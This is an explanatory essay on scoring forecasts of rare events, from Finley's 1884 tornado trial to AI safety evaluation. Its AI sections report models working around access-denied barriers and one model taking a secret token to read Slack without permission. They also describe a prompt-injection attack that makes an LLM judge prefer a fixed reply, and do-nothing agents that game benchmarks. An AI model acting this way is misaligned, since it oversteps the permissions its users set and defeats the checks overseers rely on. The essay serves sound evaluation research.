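# Verifying forecasts of rare events, from tornado warnings to AI safety evaluation

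## The two-by-two table and what AI safety evaluators count

Forecast verification means comparing forecasts with what happened to judge how good the forecasts were. Weather services do it routinely to learn whether their forecasts are improving and which of two forecasting systems does better. The methods also apply in other fields. *Forecast verification*, a reference website that meteorologists maintain, notes that they work for estimates as well, which need not be about the future.

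Forecasts of rare events have always been especially hard to verify. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, date the field of forecast verification to 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army published his tornado forecasts and critics attacked how he had scored them. They follow the meteorologist Allan Murphy in counting an event as rare when it happens in fewer than 5% of cases. They also report that the many scores now in use give conflicting ratings of the same forecasts, and that there is still no consensus on which score is best.

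AI safety evaluators test AI systems for harmful or forbidden behaviour, and the behaviour that worries them most is often rare too. Since 1884 meteorologists have found several ways a score for rare-event forecasts can mislead. For each of these, have AI safety evaluators learned the same lesson, met the problem in a new form, or overlooked it?

### The four counts

Take an invented weather service that watches one district for 1,000 days. Each morning it either issues a hail warning or does not. Hail falls on 20 of the days. The service warns on 65 days, and hail follows on 16 of them. Each day then belongs in one of four boxes:

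| | Hail | No hail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 16 hits (a) | 49 false alarms (b) | 65 |
| **No warning** | 4 misses (c) | 931 correct negatives (d) | 935 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 (n) |

Meteorologists call this a two-by-two contingency table. Machine-learning researchers call it a confusion matrix, and speak of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives where meteorologists speak of hits, false alarms, misses and correct negatives. Four quantities from the table do most of the work in both fields, under a confusing number of names:

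| Quantity | Formula | In the hail example | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (a + c)/n | 20/1,000 = 2% | prevalence, climatological probability |
| Hit rate | a/(a + c) | 16/20 = 80% | recall, sensitivity, probability of detection |
| False-alarm rate | b/(b + d) | 49/980 = 5% | false-positive rate, probability of false detection |
| Precision | a/(a + b) | 16/65 = 25% | success ratio, positive predictive value |

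The base rate depends only on the weather. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are each calculated from one column of the table. The hit rate is how often the service warned when hail fell, and the false-alarm rate is how often it warned when no hail fell. Precision is calculated from the top row and is how often hail followed a warning. A farmer who wants to know whether a warning will come before the next hailstorm needs the hit rate, and a farmer who has just received a warning needs the precision. In this example, the first farmer can be fairly confident of a warning because the hit rate is 80%, while the second will probably see no hail because the precision is only 25%.

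None of these numbers is much use alone. A service that warned every day would have a hit rate of 100%, and a service that never warned would have a false-alarm rate of zero. This is why *Forecast verification* advises readers to use the hit rate together with a measure of false alarms. Accuracy, the share of all forecasts that were correct, looks like a way round the problem because it uses all four counts. Here it is (16 + 931)/1,000, or 94.7%, and nearly all of that comes from the 931 quiet days. (Some avalanche researchers, as Ebert and Milne point out, use the words "hit rate" for accuracy, which is a different quantity from the one in the table above.)

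### False-alarm rate and false-alarm ratio

Meteorologists usually report the false-alarm ratio, b/(a + b), instead of precision. It is one minus precision, or the share of warnings that turned out wrong. For the hail service it is 49/65, or 75%. The service's false-alarm rate is 5%, one-fifteenth as large, although both figures are based on the same 49 false alarms.

The factor comes straight from the denominators. The ratio divides the false alarms by the number of warnings, and the rate divides them by the number of days without hail, so

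false-alarm ratio ÷ false-alarm rate = (b + d)/(a + b) = 980/65 ≈ 15.

When an event is common, the gap between the false-alarm ratio and the false-alarm rate is small. *Forecast verification* uses a made-up year in which rain fell on 105 of 365 days and forecasters predicted it on 120. The ratio is 0.32 and the rate is 0.15. The ratio is about twice the rate because there were about twice as many dry days (260) as forecasts of rain (120). When an event is rare and the forecaster warns sparingly, the days without the event vastly outnumber the warnings, so most warnings can be wrong even if the false-alarm rate looks negligible.

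The terms "false alarm rate" and "false alarm ratio" are so alike that specialists confuse them in print. *False alarms and close calls*, a study of US weather warnings, gave the national "false alarm rate" for tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76, and explained that only about one warning in four had come true. That figure is the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that were false. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), by the same researchers, corrected the term and reviewed its use elsewhere. Of 26 articles in American Meteorological Society journals between 2001 and 2007 that used either term, 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. The paper recommends that researchers state how they calculate their figures, which is probably the only reliable way to prevent the confusion.

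The abbreviation FAR adds to the confusion because it can stand for either the false alarm ratio or the false alarm rate. The US National Weather Service's *Glossary Forecast Verification Metrics* uses it for the ratio and warns against confusing it with the rate. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that watch other AI systems for misbehaviour, uses it for the rate. A reader used to weather statistics who saw "FAR = 5%" in an AI paper would conclude that 19 alarms in 20 were right. But if the 5% were a false alarm rate, three in four alarms would be wrong at the hail service's base rate and hit rate.

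Real detectors show the same gap. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines software meant to detect when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser. One publicly released monitor flagged 84.7% of the attacked runs and 22.1% of the others. If attackers hijacked 2% of runs, its precision would be 7.3%, so a false-alarm rate of 22% would correspond to a false-alarm ratio of about 93%.

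### Detectors, forecasters and models

In AI safety, "evaluation" refers to several activities, and the table fits some of them much better than others. The fit depends on what corresponds to the forecaster and what corresponds to the weather.

A detector is anything that flags AI behaviour as bad, such as a classifier, a probe that reads a model's internal activity, a monitor that follows an agent's actions, or a second model acting as judge. The two-by-two table fits detectors closely. A detector either issues a warning or doesn't, and the behaviour is either bad or not, so all four boxes can be filled with counts. *AutoMonitor-Bench* uses these counts to score monitors by miss rate (one minus the hit rate) and false-alarm rate, across violations of safety rules and permissions, sycophancy and bias, and the gaming of task specifications. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make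 LLM Agents Safer* (2026) is closer still to meteorology, because its detectors predict whether an agent's run will turn risky. It defines the same four counts and cautions that many correct negatives can keep accuracy high while the predictor misses much of the risk.

The two-by-two table applies equally to forecasts, which are made before the event, and to most detectors, which classify behaviour that has already happened. Ebert and Milne explain why with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list his wife gave him, while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists include butter but the man bought margarine, the detective made a mistake in his list, while the wife's list is fine and the man made a mistake in his shopping. Forecasters are like the detective because they try to fit their statements to the world. Ebert and Milne note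 that the same is true of a doctor using a diagnostic test, and a detector's output is also meant to fit the world.

The two fields differ in how well they know the truth. Meteorologists mostly ignore errors in their observations, and *Forecast verification* says they can do this as long as those errors are much smaller than the errors in the forecasts. That condition may not hold for AI behaviour. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to anticipate unethical behaviour, had several people rate its material on a scale from 0 to 5. Their average agreement was 0.469, where 1 would be perfect. When raters agree this little, some of the "misses" and "false alarms" in a detector's table will reflect disagreement about what counts as bad.

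People and models also make ordinary forecasts about AI events. Someone who puts the chance of a certain kind of AI incident this year at 10% is doing what a weather forecaster does with rain. But AI incident forecasts are often harder to verify because there is no long run of similar questions, whereas a rain forecaster gets a new case every day.

Forecasts of how often a model will misbehave are easier to check. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers make them. They take real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A language model then grades the replies for misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new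 model and compare the share of bad replies with the forecast.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts of the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, which the researchers fixed before looking at the real rates. One baseline assumed that each rate would stay where it had been for the previous model. Meteorologists call this a persistence forecast, and it is often hard to beat. The simulation did better than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better on average. It was more useful when rates changed. Across several releases, when the real rate of a misbehaviour moved by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 84% of the time. The median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as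 a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the measured rate was 35.2.

The comparison with meteorology is good but not exact. These forecasts are rates, so they don't fit in a two-by-two table unless someone first turns them into a yes-or-no question, as Williams and colleagues do when they ask whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Also, the same grader produces both the forecast and the "observed" rate. If it overlooks some form of deception in both places, the two rates will match but both will be too low. The researchers acknowledge that their graders may be imperfect.

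The two-by-two table fits poorly when evaluators score a model on its own conduct, because a model that works around a security barrier is not forecasting anything. It is like the shopper in Anscombe's story, in that if its behaviour departs from the rules, the mistake is in the behaviour. Evaluators want to know how often this happens, which in the table is the base rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for that model, contains many results of this sort. In one test, evaluators recorded whether a model looked for a way round a barrier such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Anthropic likewise reports that its model Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on overall misaligned behaviour than a comparison model in an automated audit. Neither result involves hits or false alarms by the models, so a hit rate for Astra would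 be meaningless.

The table comes back in through the measuring instrument, though. Nobody reads tens of thousands of runs by hand, so evaluators let a detector count the bad ones, and what they then have is the number of alarms, a + b, when they wanted the number of events, a + c. The two are related by

share flagged = base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate.

For the hail service this gives 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.5%. Someone who estimated the frequency of hail by counting warnings would get more than three times the true figure, mainly because of a false-alarm rate of only 5%.

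The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's evaluation, where the rate was much lower. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with both models and had a monitor grade the outcomes for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 means misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063%) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.06% would produce about 33 such flags on a model that never misbehaved. Not all of Astra's flags were false alarms, since the published examples include a case in which it pulled a secret token out of a running service and used it to read Slack messages without explicit permission. But the flag count alone does not show how many of the 34 were genuine.

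False flags and missed cases also affect the comparison between the models. The flags suggest that Astra misbehaved 53% less often than Sol. If 20 of the flags on each model were false, there would be 14 genuine cases for Astra and 53 for Sol, a reduction of 74%. If instead the monitor had a lower hit rate on Astra than on Sol, the true improvement would be smaller than the flags suggest. Neither model received a flag at level 4, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. Level 4 flags have only ever occurred by mistake or in synthetic tests, so their precision on real traffic is zero so far. Their hit rate can't be calculated because there are no known events to divide by.

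## Finley's tornado forecasts and the replies of 1884 to 1893

In the 1880s the US Army's Signal Corps ran the national weather service. In 1882 it put Sergeant John Finley in charge of investigating tornadoes and finding ways to forecast them, as Geelhart recounts in *John P. Finley's Rules for Tornado Forecasting*. During an outbreak in February 1884 Finley drew up 15 rules for recognising the conditions in which tornadoes form. He then ran a trial of regular forecasts from March to the end of May.

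The forecasts covered 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Twice a day, Finley used the 7 a.m. and 3 p.m. weather maps to state whether conditions in each district were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. When he checked the results, he treated "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavourable" as a forecast of none. A tornado forecast counted as correct if at least one funnel cloud passed clearly inside the district during the period. Finley relied on more than 800 reporting stations, which he admitted were too few to cover the area.

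Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, a history of the episode, pools the monthly figures into one two-by-two table:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 (a) | 72 (b) | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 (c) | 2,680 (d) | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 (n) |

Finley's July 1884 paper gave the percentage of forecasts that were correct but included no such table. For the whole trial, the percentage comes to (28 + 2,680)/2,803, or 96.6%. Finley made no particular claims about this figure.

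In a letter printed in the journal *Science* in August, a writer who signed as "G." wrote that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95% (quoted in Ebert and Milne). On Finley's data, someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time, on all 2,752 occasions without a tornado.

Finley and the ignoramus both get credit for the 2,680 correct negatives. Finley adds his 28 hits, and the ignoramus adds the 72 occasions when Finley gave a false alarm, so Finley finishes 44 correct forecasts behind. By this measure, a forecaster loses to the ignoramus whenever more than half of the warnings are false, however many tornadoes the forecaster correctly predicts. Finley did beat the ignoramus in the eight-hour forecasts for May. He warned ten times and was right eight times, so he got 550 of 558 forecasts right, while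 the ignoramus would have got 544. But his 16-hour forecasts that month had only three hits from 22 warnings, and the ignoramus wins over May as a whole.

Finley's partial defence was that forecasts of unfavourable conditions also needed careful study. Hazen developed the point in *Verification of Tornado Predictions* (1887), arguing that tornadoes occur mainly on perhaps 50 days a year, and that on such a day it takes knowledge to say which districts will escape. This is a fair argument for giving credit to some of the 2,680 correct negatives, but not for counting them all equally, because many must have been for quiet days when nobody expected a tornado anywhere.

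### Gilbert's two ratios

The first full reply came in September 1884 from Grove Karl Gilbert, a geologist at the US Geological Survey. Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, reprints its opening paragraphs, in which Gilbert welcomes the forecasts as encouraging progress and objects only to the scoring. He wrote that Finley's fallacy was to class forecasts of a tornado and of no tornado together as if they were equally difficult, and that anyone could match or beat Finley's percentages "without any study of the meteorological record" by never forecasting a tornado.

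Gilbert's first remedy was to leave the correct negatives out. His "ratio of verification", which meteorologists now know as the threat score, is

a/(a + b + c) = 28/(28 + 72 + 23) = 0.228.

The denominator takes in every occasion with a tornado forecast, a tornado, or both. Finley matched forecast to tornado on 23% of them.

Gilbert saw at once that the ratio was not good enough, because it depends on how common the event is. He showed this by treating the absence of a tornado as the event. The ratio is then 2,680/(2,680 + 72 + 23), or 0.966, which looks excellent, although the same forecasts look poor when a tornado is the event.

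His second remedy was to subtract the successes that luck would bring. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times, and a tornado occurred on 51 of 2,803 occasions. If he had scattered his 100 warnings at random, he could have expected 100 × 51/2,803, or about 1.8, to be right. Gilbert took this number, written here as a*, away from both the top and the bottom of the ratio:

(a − a*)/(a + b + c − a*) = 26.2/121.2 = 0.216, where a* = (a + b)(a + c)/n.

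Gilbert named the result the "ratio of success", and it is now usually called the Gilbert skill score. A perfect forecaster scores 1, one who does no better than chance scores 0, and one who does worse than chance scores below 0.

The correction hardly changes the figure for tornadoes, because chance accounts for fewer than two of the 28 hits. It greatly changes the figure for "no tornado" forecasts, because a random forecaster with Finley's totals would have had about 2,653.8 correct negatives, only 26.2 fewer than Finley had. The corrected ratio for "no tornado" is therefore 26.2/121.2, or 0.216, the same as for tornadoes. The ratios match because, with the row and column totals fixed, each additional hit requires an additional correct negative, so the excess over chance must be the same for both.

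Others soon tried the ratios on new forecasts. According to Hazen, Finley asked several people in 1885 to join the discussion. Hazen took the forecasts for June of that year, counted 8 hits, 32 false alarms and 13 misses, and got a ratio of verification of 15%. George Curtis studied the same month and, as Murphy reports, got 21% for the first ratio and 14% for the corrected one.

Hazen and Curtis both blamed the fixed districts. Hazen complained that Gilbert's method would count a tornado five miles outside Finley's forecast district as two errors, a false alarm in that district and a miss in the next. He gave partial credit for near misses, which raised the June figure to 49%. But he chose the weights himself, so the new figure was no more objective than the old one. Curtis proposed changing the forecasts instead. He wanted forecasters to place a rectangle of 400 by 600 miles wherever they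 expected tornadoes that day. Murphy notes that official tornado forecasts took much the same form in the 1950s.

### Peirce's infallible and ignorant forecasters

In November 1884 the logician and philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce took a different approach in a short note in *Science*. He assumed that two methods of forecasting are equally good if, in the long run, they put the same numbers in the four boxes, regardless of how they work. Peirce could therefore replace Finley with any imaginary forecaster who would produce the same table.

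He chose a mixture. On a fraction i of occasions, an infallible forecaster makes the forecast. On the rest, someone ignorant of the future issues warnings at random, at some rate r. Every tornado on the infallible forecaster's occasions gets a warning, and so does a fraction r of the others. False alarms come only from the ignorant forecaster. This gives two equations:

hit rate = i + (1 − i)r

false-alarm rate = (1 − i)r

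Subtracting the second from the first removes r:

i = hit rate − false-alarm rate = a/(a + c) − b/(b + d).

For Finley this is 0.549 − 0.026, or 0.523. His table is what one would expect if an infallible forecaster had made 52.3% of the forecasts and the rest had come from an ignorant one who warned of a tornado in about 5.5% of his. Peirce used i as the measure of success, and it is now called the Peirce score.

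Peirce's number is more than twice Gilbert's, mainly because false alarms lower it so little. Finley's 72 false alarms outnumber his hits by more than two to one, but Peirce's formula divides them by the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, so together they lower the score by less than three percentage points. Peirce also gave a formula for the average profit from a forecast, and William Nichols took that subject further in 1890.

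### Doolittle's product, and a measure he thought worthless

M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician in Washington, presented a third approach in December 1884. He argued that success depends on two fractions, the share of warnings that come true (28/100) and the share of tornadoes that get a warning (28/51), and that a measure should multiply them. The product is 0.154. He then corrected each part for chance, which gives

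(ad − bc)²/[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] = 0.142.

Doolittle concluded from these two figures that 92.3% of Finley's success with tornadoes was skill (0.142/0.154) and 7.7% was luck. He attributed 14.7% of the success of the "no tornado" forecasts to skill and 85.3% to luck.

As Doolittle himself pointed out, a forecaster who gets every forecast wrong scores a perfect 1, because the measure's numerator is a square. This makes some sense if the aim is to measure how closely forecasts and weather are connected, since anyone could use such forecasts by believing the opposite, but it is absurd as a grade for the forecaster.

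Henry Farquhar raised a deeper objection before Doolittle's paper was in print. Doolittle's formula is the product of two simpler ones. The first is Peirce's, a/(a + c) − b/(b + d), which is the share of tornadoes that were forecast minus the share of non-tornado cases in which a tornado was forecast. The second, a/(a + b) − c/(c + d), is the share of tornado forecasts that were followed by a tornado minus the share of no-tornado forecasts that were. Henry Helm Clayton proposed this second formula as a score in 1927, and it now bears his name. Farquhar thought that either formula could be used alone, but that multiplying them confused the question of how much of the weather the forecaster foresaw with the question of how many forecasts came true.

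Doolittle replied, in a passage Ebert and Milne quote, by adapting Peirce's story. Peirce had imagined a prophet who always knows what the weather will do. Doolittle imagined a Djinn who reads the forecasts and makes the weather obey them on a certain fraction of occasions, leaving the rest to chance. The reasoning that gave Peirce his formula then gives the second one. Doolittle meant this to defend using both formulas, but Ebert and Milne use it to argue against the second. They argue that forecasters, like the detective in Anscombe's story, try to fit their statements to the world, so a measure based on a being who fits the world to the statements is wrong for them. It would be a joke, they say, for a forecaster to plead that more tornadoes would have meant a better score.

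In 1888 Doolittle returned to the subject and tried out yet another formula. He took Finley's own measure, the proportion correct, and corrected it for chance in Gilbert's way. A random forecaster with Finley's totals would have been right 94.7% of the time. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, so of the 5.3 points that separate chance from perfection he had gained 1.9:

(accuracy − accuracy by chance)/(1 − accuracy by chance) = 0.355.

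Put another way, a random forecaster would have made about 147 errors and Finley made 95, a reduction of 36%. This is the Heidke score, although Paul Heidke would not publish it until 1926. In terms of the four counts it is

2(ad − bc)/[(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)].

Doolittle worked out a correction for chance but rejected it. He thought Finley's mistake was to average two quite different kinds of forecast. Warnings came true 28% of the time and "no tornado" forecasts 99% of the time, so an average of the two gives little information about either. He wrote that taking chance out of such mixtures "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

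### Why one table gives so many numbers

By 1888 the same 2,803 forecasts had scores of 0.966, 0.228, 0.216, 0.523, 0.142 and 0.355. The first two include no correction for chance. The other four all do, and they agree exactly on what that correction is. Finley had 26.2 more hits than chance would have given him. The measures differ in what they compare those extra hits with:

| Measure | Divide the 26.2 extra hits by | Result |
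|---|---|---|
| Gilbert's corrected ratio | The extra hits plus all 95 errors (121.2) | 0.216 |
| Doolittle's corrected accuracy | The extra hits plus half the errors (73.7) | 0.355 |
| Peirce's measure | The extra hits of someone who forecast all 51 tornadoes and nothing else (50.1) | 0.523 |
| Clayton's measure | The extra hits if all 100 warnings had come true and no other tornado had occurred (96.4) | 0.271 |

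Doolittle's measure of 1885 is the product of the last two rows, 0.523 × 0.271 = 0.142.

Some of these differences are only a matter of scale. Gilbert's corrected ratio and Doolittle's corrected accuracy are both calculated from extra hits and errors. If G is Gilbert's value, Doolittle's is 2G/(1 + G), so the two measures always rank forecasters in the same order.

Peirce's measure and Gilbert's corrected ratio can disagree about which forecaster is better. Suppose a rival had issued 500 warnings over the same period, catching 45 of the 51 tornadoes and raising 455 false alarms. The rival would score 0.717 on Peirce's measure against Finley's 0.523, but only 0.072 on Gilbert's corrected ratio against Finley's 0.216. Both calculations are correct, but the formulas give very different weights to the rival's 17 additional tornadoes caught and 383 additional false alarms. The table alone cannot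 show which weighting is right, because that depends on how much harm a missed tornado does compared with a false alarm.

### Köppen, Clayton and the case for publishing the whole table

In an 1893 paper, the German climatologist Wladimir Köppen called Gilbert's and Peirce's measures "ingenious" but "one sided". He thought it was almost as impossible to put a simple number on the worth of a prediction as on the worth of a person or a nation. The paper repeats much of one from 1884 that historians generally credit to him.

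His alternative was to look at what happened after each kind of forecast. If forecasts contain real information, different forecasts should have different weather after them. Köppen illustrated this with two sets of temperature forecasts for Hamburg in the summer of 1883:

| Forecast | Warm weather followed | Normal | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A month ahead:** warm | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| **A month ahead:** cold | 14% | 32% | 54% |
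| **Daily:** warm | 77% | 15% | 8% |
| **Daily:** cold | 0% | 5% | 95% |

Even without a formula, it is clear that the daily forecasts were good and the month-ahead forecasts were useless. Much the same weather followed whichever month-ahead forecast the forecaster issued.

Köppen set out Finley's results in the same way. A tornado followed 28% of the tornado forecasts and 0.9% of the others. Finley could therefore identify periods when a tornado was about 33 times as likely as in his "no tornado" periods, but most of his warnings were false. Accuracy shows neither fact, and each of the single scores combines them into one figure.

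Clayton, who worked at Blue Hill Observatory in Massachusetts, made a similar case in 1889. He published a table of 154 forecasts from the first three months of that year, with a row for each kind of weather predicted and a column for each kind that occurred. Fair weather followed 85 of the 99 "fair" forecasts, and snow followed five. Only 6 of the 17 "cloudy" forecasts came true, and fair weather followed nine. Clayton liked this layout because a forecaster could see at a glance which kinds of forecast needed work.

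Clayton was less opposed to single-number scores than Köppen was. He said an advantage of the table was that anyone could calculate a score from it, and he used it to calculate Gilbert's corrected ratio for fair weather, getting 0.37. He also saw a weakness in the ratio, because Gilbert estimated chance success from how often the event occurred during the trial, which the forecaster could not have known beforehand. Clayton preferred to use its frequency in earlier years. Murphy agrees that Gilbert's choice gives forecasters too little credit, since it does not reward them for realising that a season will be unusual.

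The advice to publish the table has held up better than any of the formulas. A reader can calculate every score in this section from the four counts, including scores invented after 1884, but cannot recover the counts from a score alone. However, a weather service choosing between two forecasting methods still needs a way to rank them. Köppen advised weather services to keep detailed tables for their own use and to give the public a short, direct account with concrete examples and the opinion of specialists.

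### A century of reinvention

The debate died down after 1893, and later researchers unknowingly reinvented most of its formulas. Gilbert's first ratio, a/(a + b + c), has the longest record of reinvention. The botanist Paul Jaccard published it in 1908 as a way of comparing two sets. In 1949 two US meteorologists, Palmer and Allen, devised it as the threat score, to keep the many dry days from dominating their scores for rain forecasts. In 1975 Donaldson and colleagues, working on severe storms, proposed it as the critical success index.

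Machine-learning researchers arrived at Gilbert's measure through the F1 score, which is 2a/(2a + b + c), the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) traces F1 to work on information retrieval by C. J. van Rijsbergen in 1974. It describes F1 as a reinvention of Dice's measure, which it considers a faulty reinvention of Jaccard's because distances based on Dice's measure can make a detour shorter than the direct route. *Evaluation of Performance Measures for Classifiers Comparison* (2011) lists other names for F1, including Sørensen's similarity coefficient and Hellden's mean accuracy index. *F* (2020), a paper on evaluating classifiers, transformed F1 into F1/(2 − F1) to make it easier to interpret, named the result F-star, and noted that this was the Jaccard coefficient. For Finley's forecasts, F1 is 0.371 and F-star is 0.228, the figure Gilbert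 calculated in 1884.

Peirce's measure has a similar history. The statistician William Youden introduced it to medicine in 1950 as sensitivity plus specificity minus one. In 1954 Kuipers, in the Netherlands, devised a similar measure that used past climate to correct for chance, as Clayton had wanted. John Flueck presented Peirce's original formula in 1987 as the "true skill statistic". He acknowledged Peirce in a footnote, but added that Clayton's measure was the same. The two are equal only when the number of warnings equals the number of events. Finley warned about twice as often as tornadoes occurred, and his forecasts score 0.523 on Peirce's measure and 0.271 on Clayton's.

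The measure that Doolittle dismissed as worthless later became widely used. Heidke published it in 1926, and in 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced the same calculation as kappa, a measure of how far two raters agree. EUMeTrain's *Heidke Skill Score (HSS)*, a training page for forecasters, gives the score in a form that matches kappa, subtracting the accuracy expected by chance from the actual accuracy and dividing the result by one minus the accuracy expected by chance. Doolittle's product of 1885 is the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables.

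| Measure of the 1880s | Meteorology | Medicine and statistics | Information retrieval and machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbert's ratio of verification (1884) | Threat score (1949), critical success index (1975) | Jaccard index (1908) | F-star (2020); F1 is the same measure on another scale |
| Gilbert's ratio of success (1884) | Gilbert skill score (1990), equitable threat score (1994) | Gilbert skill score, borrowed from meteorology | No common name |
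| Peirce's measure (1884) | True skill statistic (1987), Peirce score; Kuipers's index (1954) is a near relative | Youden's J (1950) | Recall minus fallout (1960s) |
| Doolittle's product (1885) | Seldom used under its own name | Squared correlation, r²; also chi-squared divided by n | Square of the Matthews correlation coefficient |
| Doolittle's corrected accuracy (1888) | Heidke score (1926) | Cohen's kappa (1960) | Cohen's kappa |

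Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010) showed in *Equitability revisited* that the "equitable threat score" is not equitable, meaning that it doesn't give all random forecasters the same expected score.

Murphy attributes much of this repeated rediscovery to neglect. Bibliographies published from the late 1930s onwards listed most of the early papers, but few people looked them up, and meteorologists in general paid little attention to verification. Even Murphy, who had specialised in the subject for years, did not know before writing the history that Doolittle had reached the Heidke score first. He also notes that the boundaries between disciplines were looser in the 19th century. A geologist, a logician and a mathematician made the main contributions, and Doolittle's papers appeared in the bulletin of a Washington philosophical society, where a later meteorologist would have had little reason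 to look.

Neglect by meteorologists can't explain the rediscoveries by Jaccard, Youden and Cohen, who had no obvious reason to read about tornadoes. A likelier explanation is that four counts can be combined into only a limited number of sensible formulas. Palmer and Allen had too many dry days, Gilbert had too many days without tornadoes, and anyone with that problem who drops the correct negatives will probably end up with a/(a + b + c). Scores are sometimes borrowed with full credit. *Using Critical Success Index or Gilbert Skill Score as composite measures* (2023) recommends both scores for studies of epilepsy diagnosis, and the rest of its title credits weather forecasting as the source.

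Reinvention wasted effort, and it also separated the formulas from their inventors' objections to them. Gilbert abandoned his first ratio in the same paper that introduced it because it depends on how common the event is. F1 has the same defect. On Finley's table, it is 0.371 if the event is a tornado and 0.983 if the event is the absence of one. Yet F1 is now standard in information retrieval and language processing, and Ebert and Milne quote a remark that researchers in those fields can hardly publish without it.

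## AI benchmarks that reward doing nothing

A forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have scored well in 1884 because nearly every case had no tornado. AI evaluators face the same problem when the correct outcome of a task is no change, or when a test contains only requests that a model should refuse. A system that ignores its input can then score well, sometimes perfectly.

### Agents that do nothing

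Tau-bench tests whether an AI agent can serve customers while following a company's rules. The agent talks with a customer and can look up and change records in a database. Afterwards, an automatic check compares the database with the state it should be in, and for some tasks it also looks for certain text in the agent's replies. Some tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer might want to cancel a non-refundable ticket for a refund. The agent should look up the booking, see that the rules forbid a refund and refuse the request, which leaves the database unchanged.

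An agent can also leave the database unchanged by never looking at it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that stops immediately. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o passed only 35% of the airline tasks. Another trivial agent, which put all the data it could find into its reply, did slightly better than the first, with 40% and 9.6%, because a few tasks only check whether the reply contains a piece of text from the database.

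Tau-bench also has a stricter measure, the share of tasks that an agent passes on every one of several attempts. Most agents score lower on it as the number of attempts grows, because their results vary from one attempt to the next. The do-nothing agent gets the same results every time, so its score stays at 38%.

The GPT-4o agent may have had some skill even though it scored lower than the do-nothing agent. Its score of 35% could mean that it completed 56% of the possible tasks and failed all the impossible ones, or that it turned down most of the impossible requests and completed none of the possible tasks. Separate pass rates for the two kinds of task would distinguish these cases. For the same reason, Köppen wanted to see what followed each kind of forecast.

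### Fixed replies that win comparisons

In some benchmarks, a language model judges which of two replies is better. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested several of these benchmarks with "null models", which give the same reply to every instruction. One of them, AlpacaEval 2.0, has 805 instructions, and a version of GPT-4 compares each reply with one that GPT-4 wrote.

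Simple null models, which give the same fixed reply to every prompt, all won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. Some of the replies praised their own accuracy and clarity, and one told the judge to ignore its directions and choose that reply. In this respect AlpacaEval was much better than Finley's percentage, which gave 98% to a forecaster who always predicted no tornado.

To win, the researchers had to attack the judge with a fixed reply that imitated the layout of its instructions, so that the judge treated the reply as a new task with two empty answers. This reply won 76.8% of comparisons after AlpacaEval's usual adjustment for length. Adding a string of text found by automated trial and error raised the figure to 86.5%. The best verified result for a real model at the time was 57.5%. The researchers had tuned the string on a different set of instructions, so the attack didn't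 depend on knowing the benchmark's questions. The same approach scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, where the best real model scored 82.6, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best scored 8.96.

These results resemble Finley's but have a different cause. Finley's percentage was misleading because of the mix of cases, which a better formula would have fixed, but no formula would have helped AlpacaEval, because the judge's verdicts were wrong. Zheng and colleagues expected human judges to give such replies no wins. The remedy is a judge that is harder to fool, which is a requirement in the checklist that Zhu and colleagues published in 2025. Of the ten widely used agent benchmarks they checked, only WebArena used a language model as judge, and it did not meet the requirement. Its judge also accepted an empty reply on tasks where the correct answer was "N/A".

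### Models that refuse everything

Many safety tests give a model harmful requests and count how many it refuses. Refusing a request amounts to flagging it as harmful, so the model acts as a detector. A model that refuses everything has a hit rate of 100%, like a weather service that warns every day. If every request in the test is harmful, the "no event" column of the two-by-two table is empty, so the test cannot record any false alarms.

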